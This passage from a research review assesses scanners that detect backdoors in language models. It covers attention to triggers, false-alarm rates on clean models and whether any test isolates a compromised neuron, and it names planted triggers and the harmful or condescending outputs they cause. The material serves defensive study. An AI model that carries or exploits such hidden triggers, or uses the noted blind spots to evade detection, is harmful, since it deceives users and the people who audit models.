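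One sign of a backdoor is that the trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. The scanner also checks whether a candidate trigger makes the output more predictable and different from the usual response. For backdoors with a fixed response, it reports a model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

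This method found 36 of 41 such backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. An instruction such as "Reply only with OK" would also make the answers alike, so the lack of false alarms may depend on clean models seldom reproducing such instructions.

BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches for the target response by looking for tokens that strongly predict one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often ranked other strings above the real target, so BAIT needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. Ordinary set phrases may cause this, since their words also predict one another.

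An ordinary word may also activate a planted backdoor by accident. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that substitute words also produced harmful responses. A scanner therefore can't classify a word as a natural trigger just because the attacker didn't choose it.

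Not every backdoored model reproduces its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the franchise, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This experiment tested free generation, not the full scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers can use to identify their own models. Such triggers are deliberate but harmless, so whether missing one is an error depends on the scanner's purpose.

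### Attention to triggers in clean and poisoned models

Researchers in the TrojAI programme also studied attention in a Llama 2 model that gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". Some attention heads (the parallel units that calculate attention) focused on the current or previous word, while others linked related words that were further apart. Both are ordinary patterns in language models.

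They also compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions that produced condescending output after the word "thick" or "seriously". For each word in a prompt, they calculated the share of attention it received from later words, averaged over all heads and layers. Measuring the same trigger word in clean and poisoned models helps separate the effect of poisoning from the word's ordinary role.

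The study appears under the heading of natural trojans, but all its triggers were planted, so it can't show whether words that act as triggers in a clean model receive attention in the same way. To find out, the researchers would have to identify such words and compare them with both planted triggers and harmless words. A buyer who had a clean version of the model for the comparison could use that version instead.

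### How many clean models the scanners faced

Most of these methods have been tested on very few clean models. The table's last column gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the clean models are representative.

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 45% |
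| Khilar, with rescaling | All in the test | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Bulut, main backdoor | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 4% |

If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, even Bulut's observed rate of 2.2% would produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoor found.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labels models as backdoored, suspicious or clean. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models correctly. It labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, as suspicious. If "suspicious" counts as a warning, the false-alarm rate is 100%. If it doesn't, the rate is zero, but the scanner misses one backdoor. Tanveer explains that rare and special tokens can cause unusual activations in clean models. These results may overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer refined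 its rules on the same models.

### Whether any test isolates a compromised neuron

None of these tests isolates a compromised neuron in a language model. To do so, a scanner would have to choose the neuron without knowing the trigger, then show that activating it produces the target response and that the trigger stops working when the neuron is held at its normal activation. The same procedure would also have to avoid flagging strong benign neurons in clean models.

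Bulut's script lists tokens associated with the neurons whose weights changed most, but the reviewer judges the whole model. Bulut also describes an experiment in which language models audited larger models, some with backdoors planted by editing a few neurons. One auditor flagged one of the 103 unedited models, and another flagged two. But the first auditor gave no verdict on the other 102, so its single false alarm is weak evidence of its accuracy.

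Antoun and colleagues came closer with the learned direction that made most English texts continue in French, but they already knew the trigger when they selected that direction, and a direction combines many neurons. They also found that features that recognise a trigger often do not control the response. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the model responded reliably to the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the change of language. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, could stop it.

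A backdoored model may not always have a separate compromised component. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters reuse attention heads that normally represent the output language. A scanner that looks for an abnormal component could miss such a backdoor, and one that flags the shared heads could also flag clean models.
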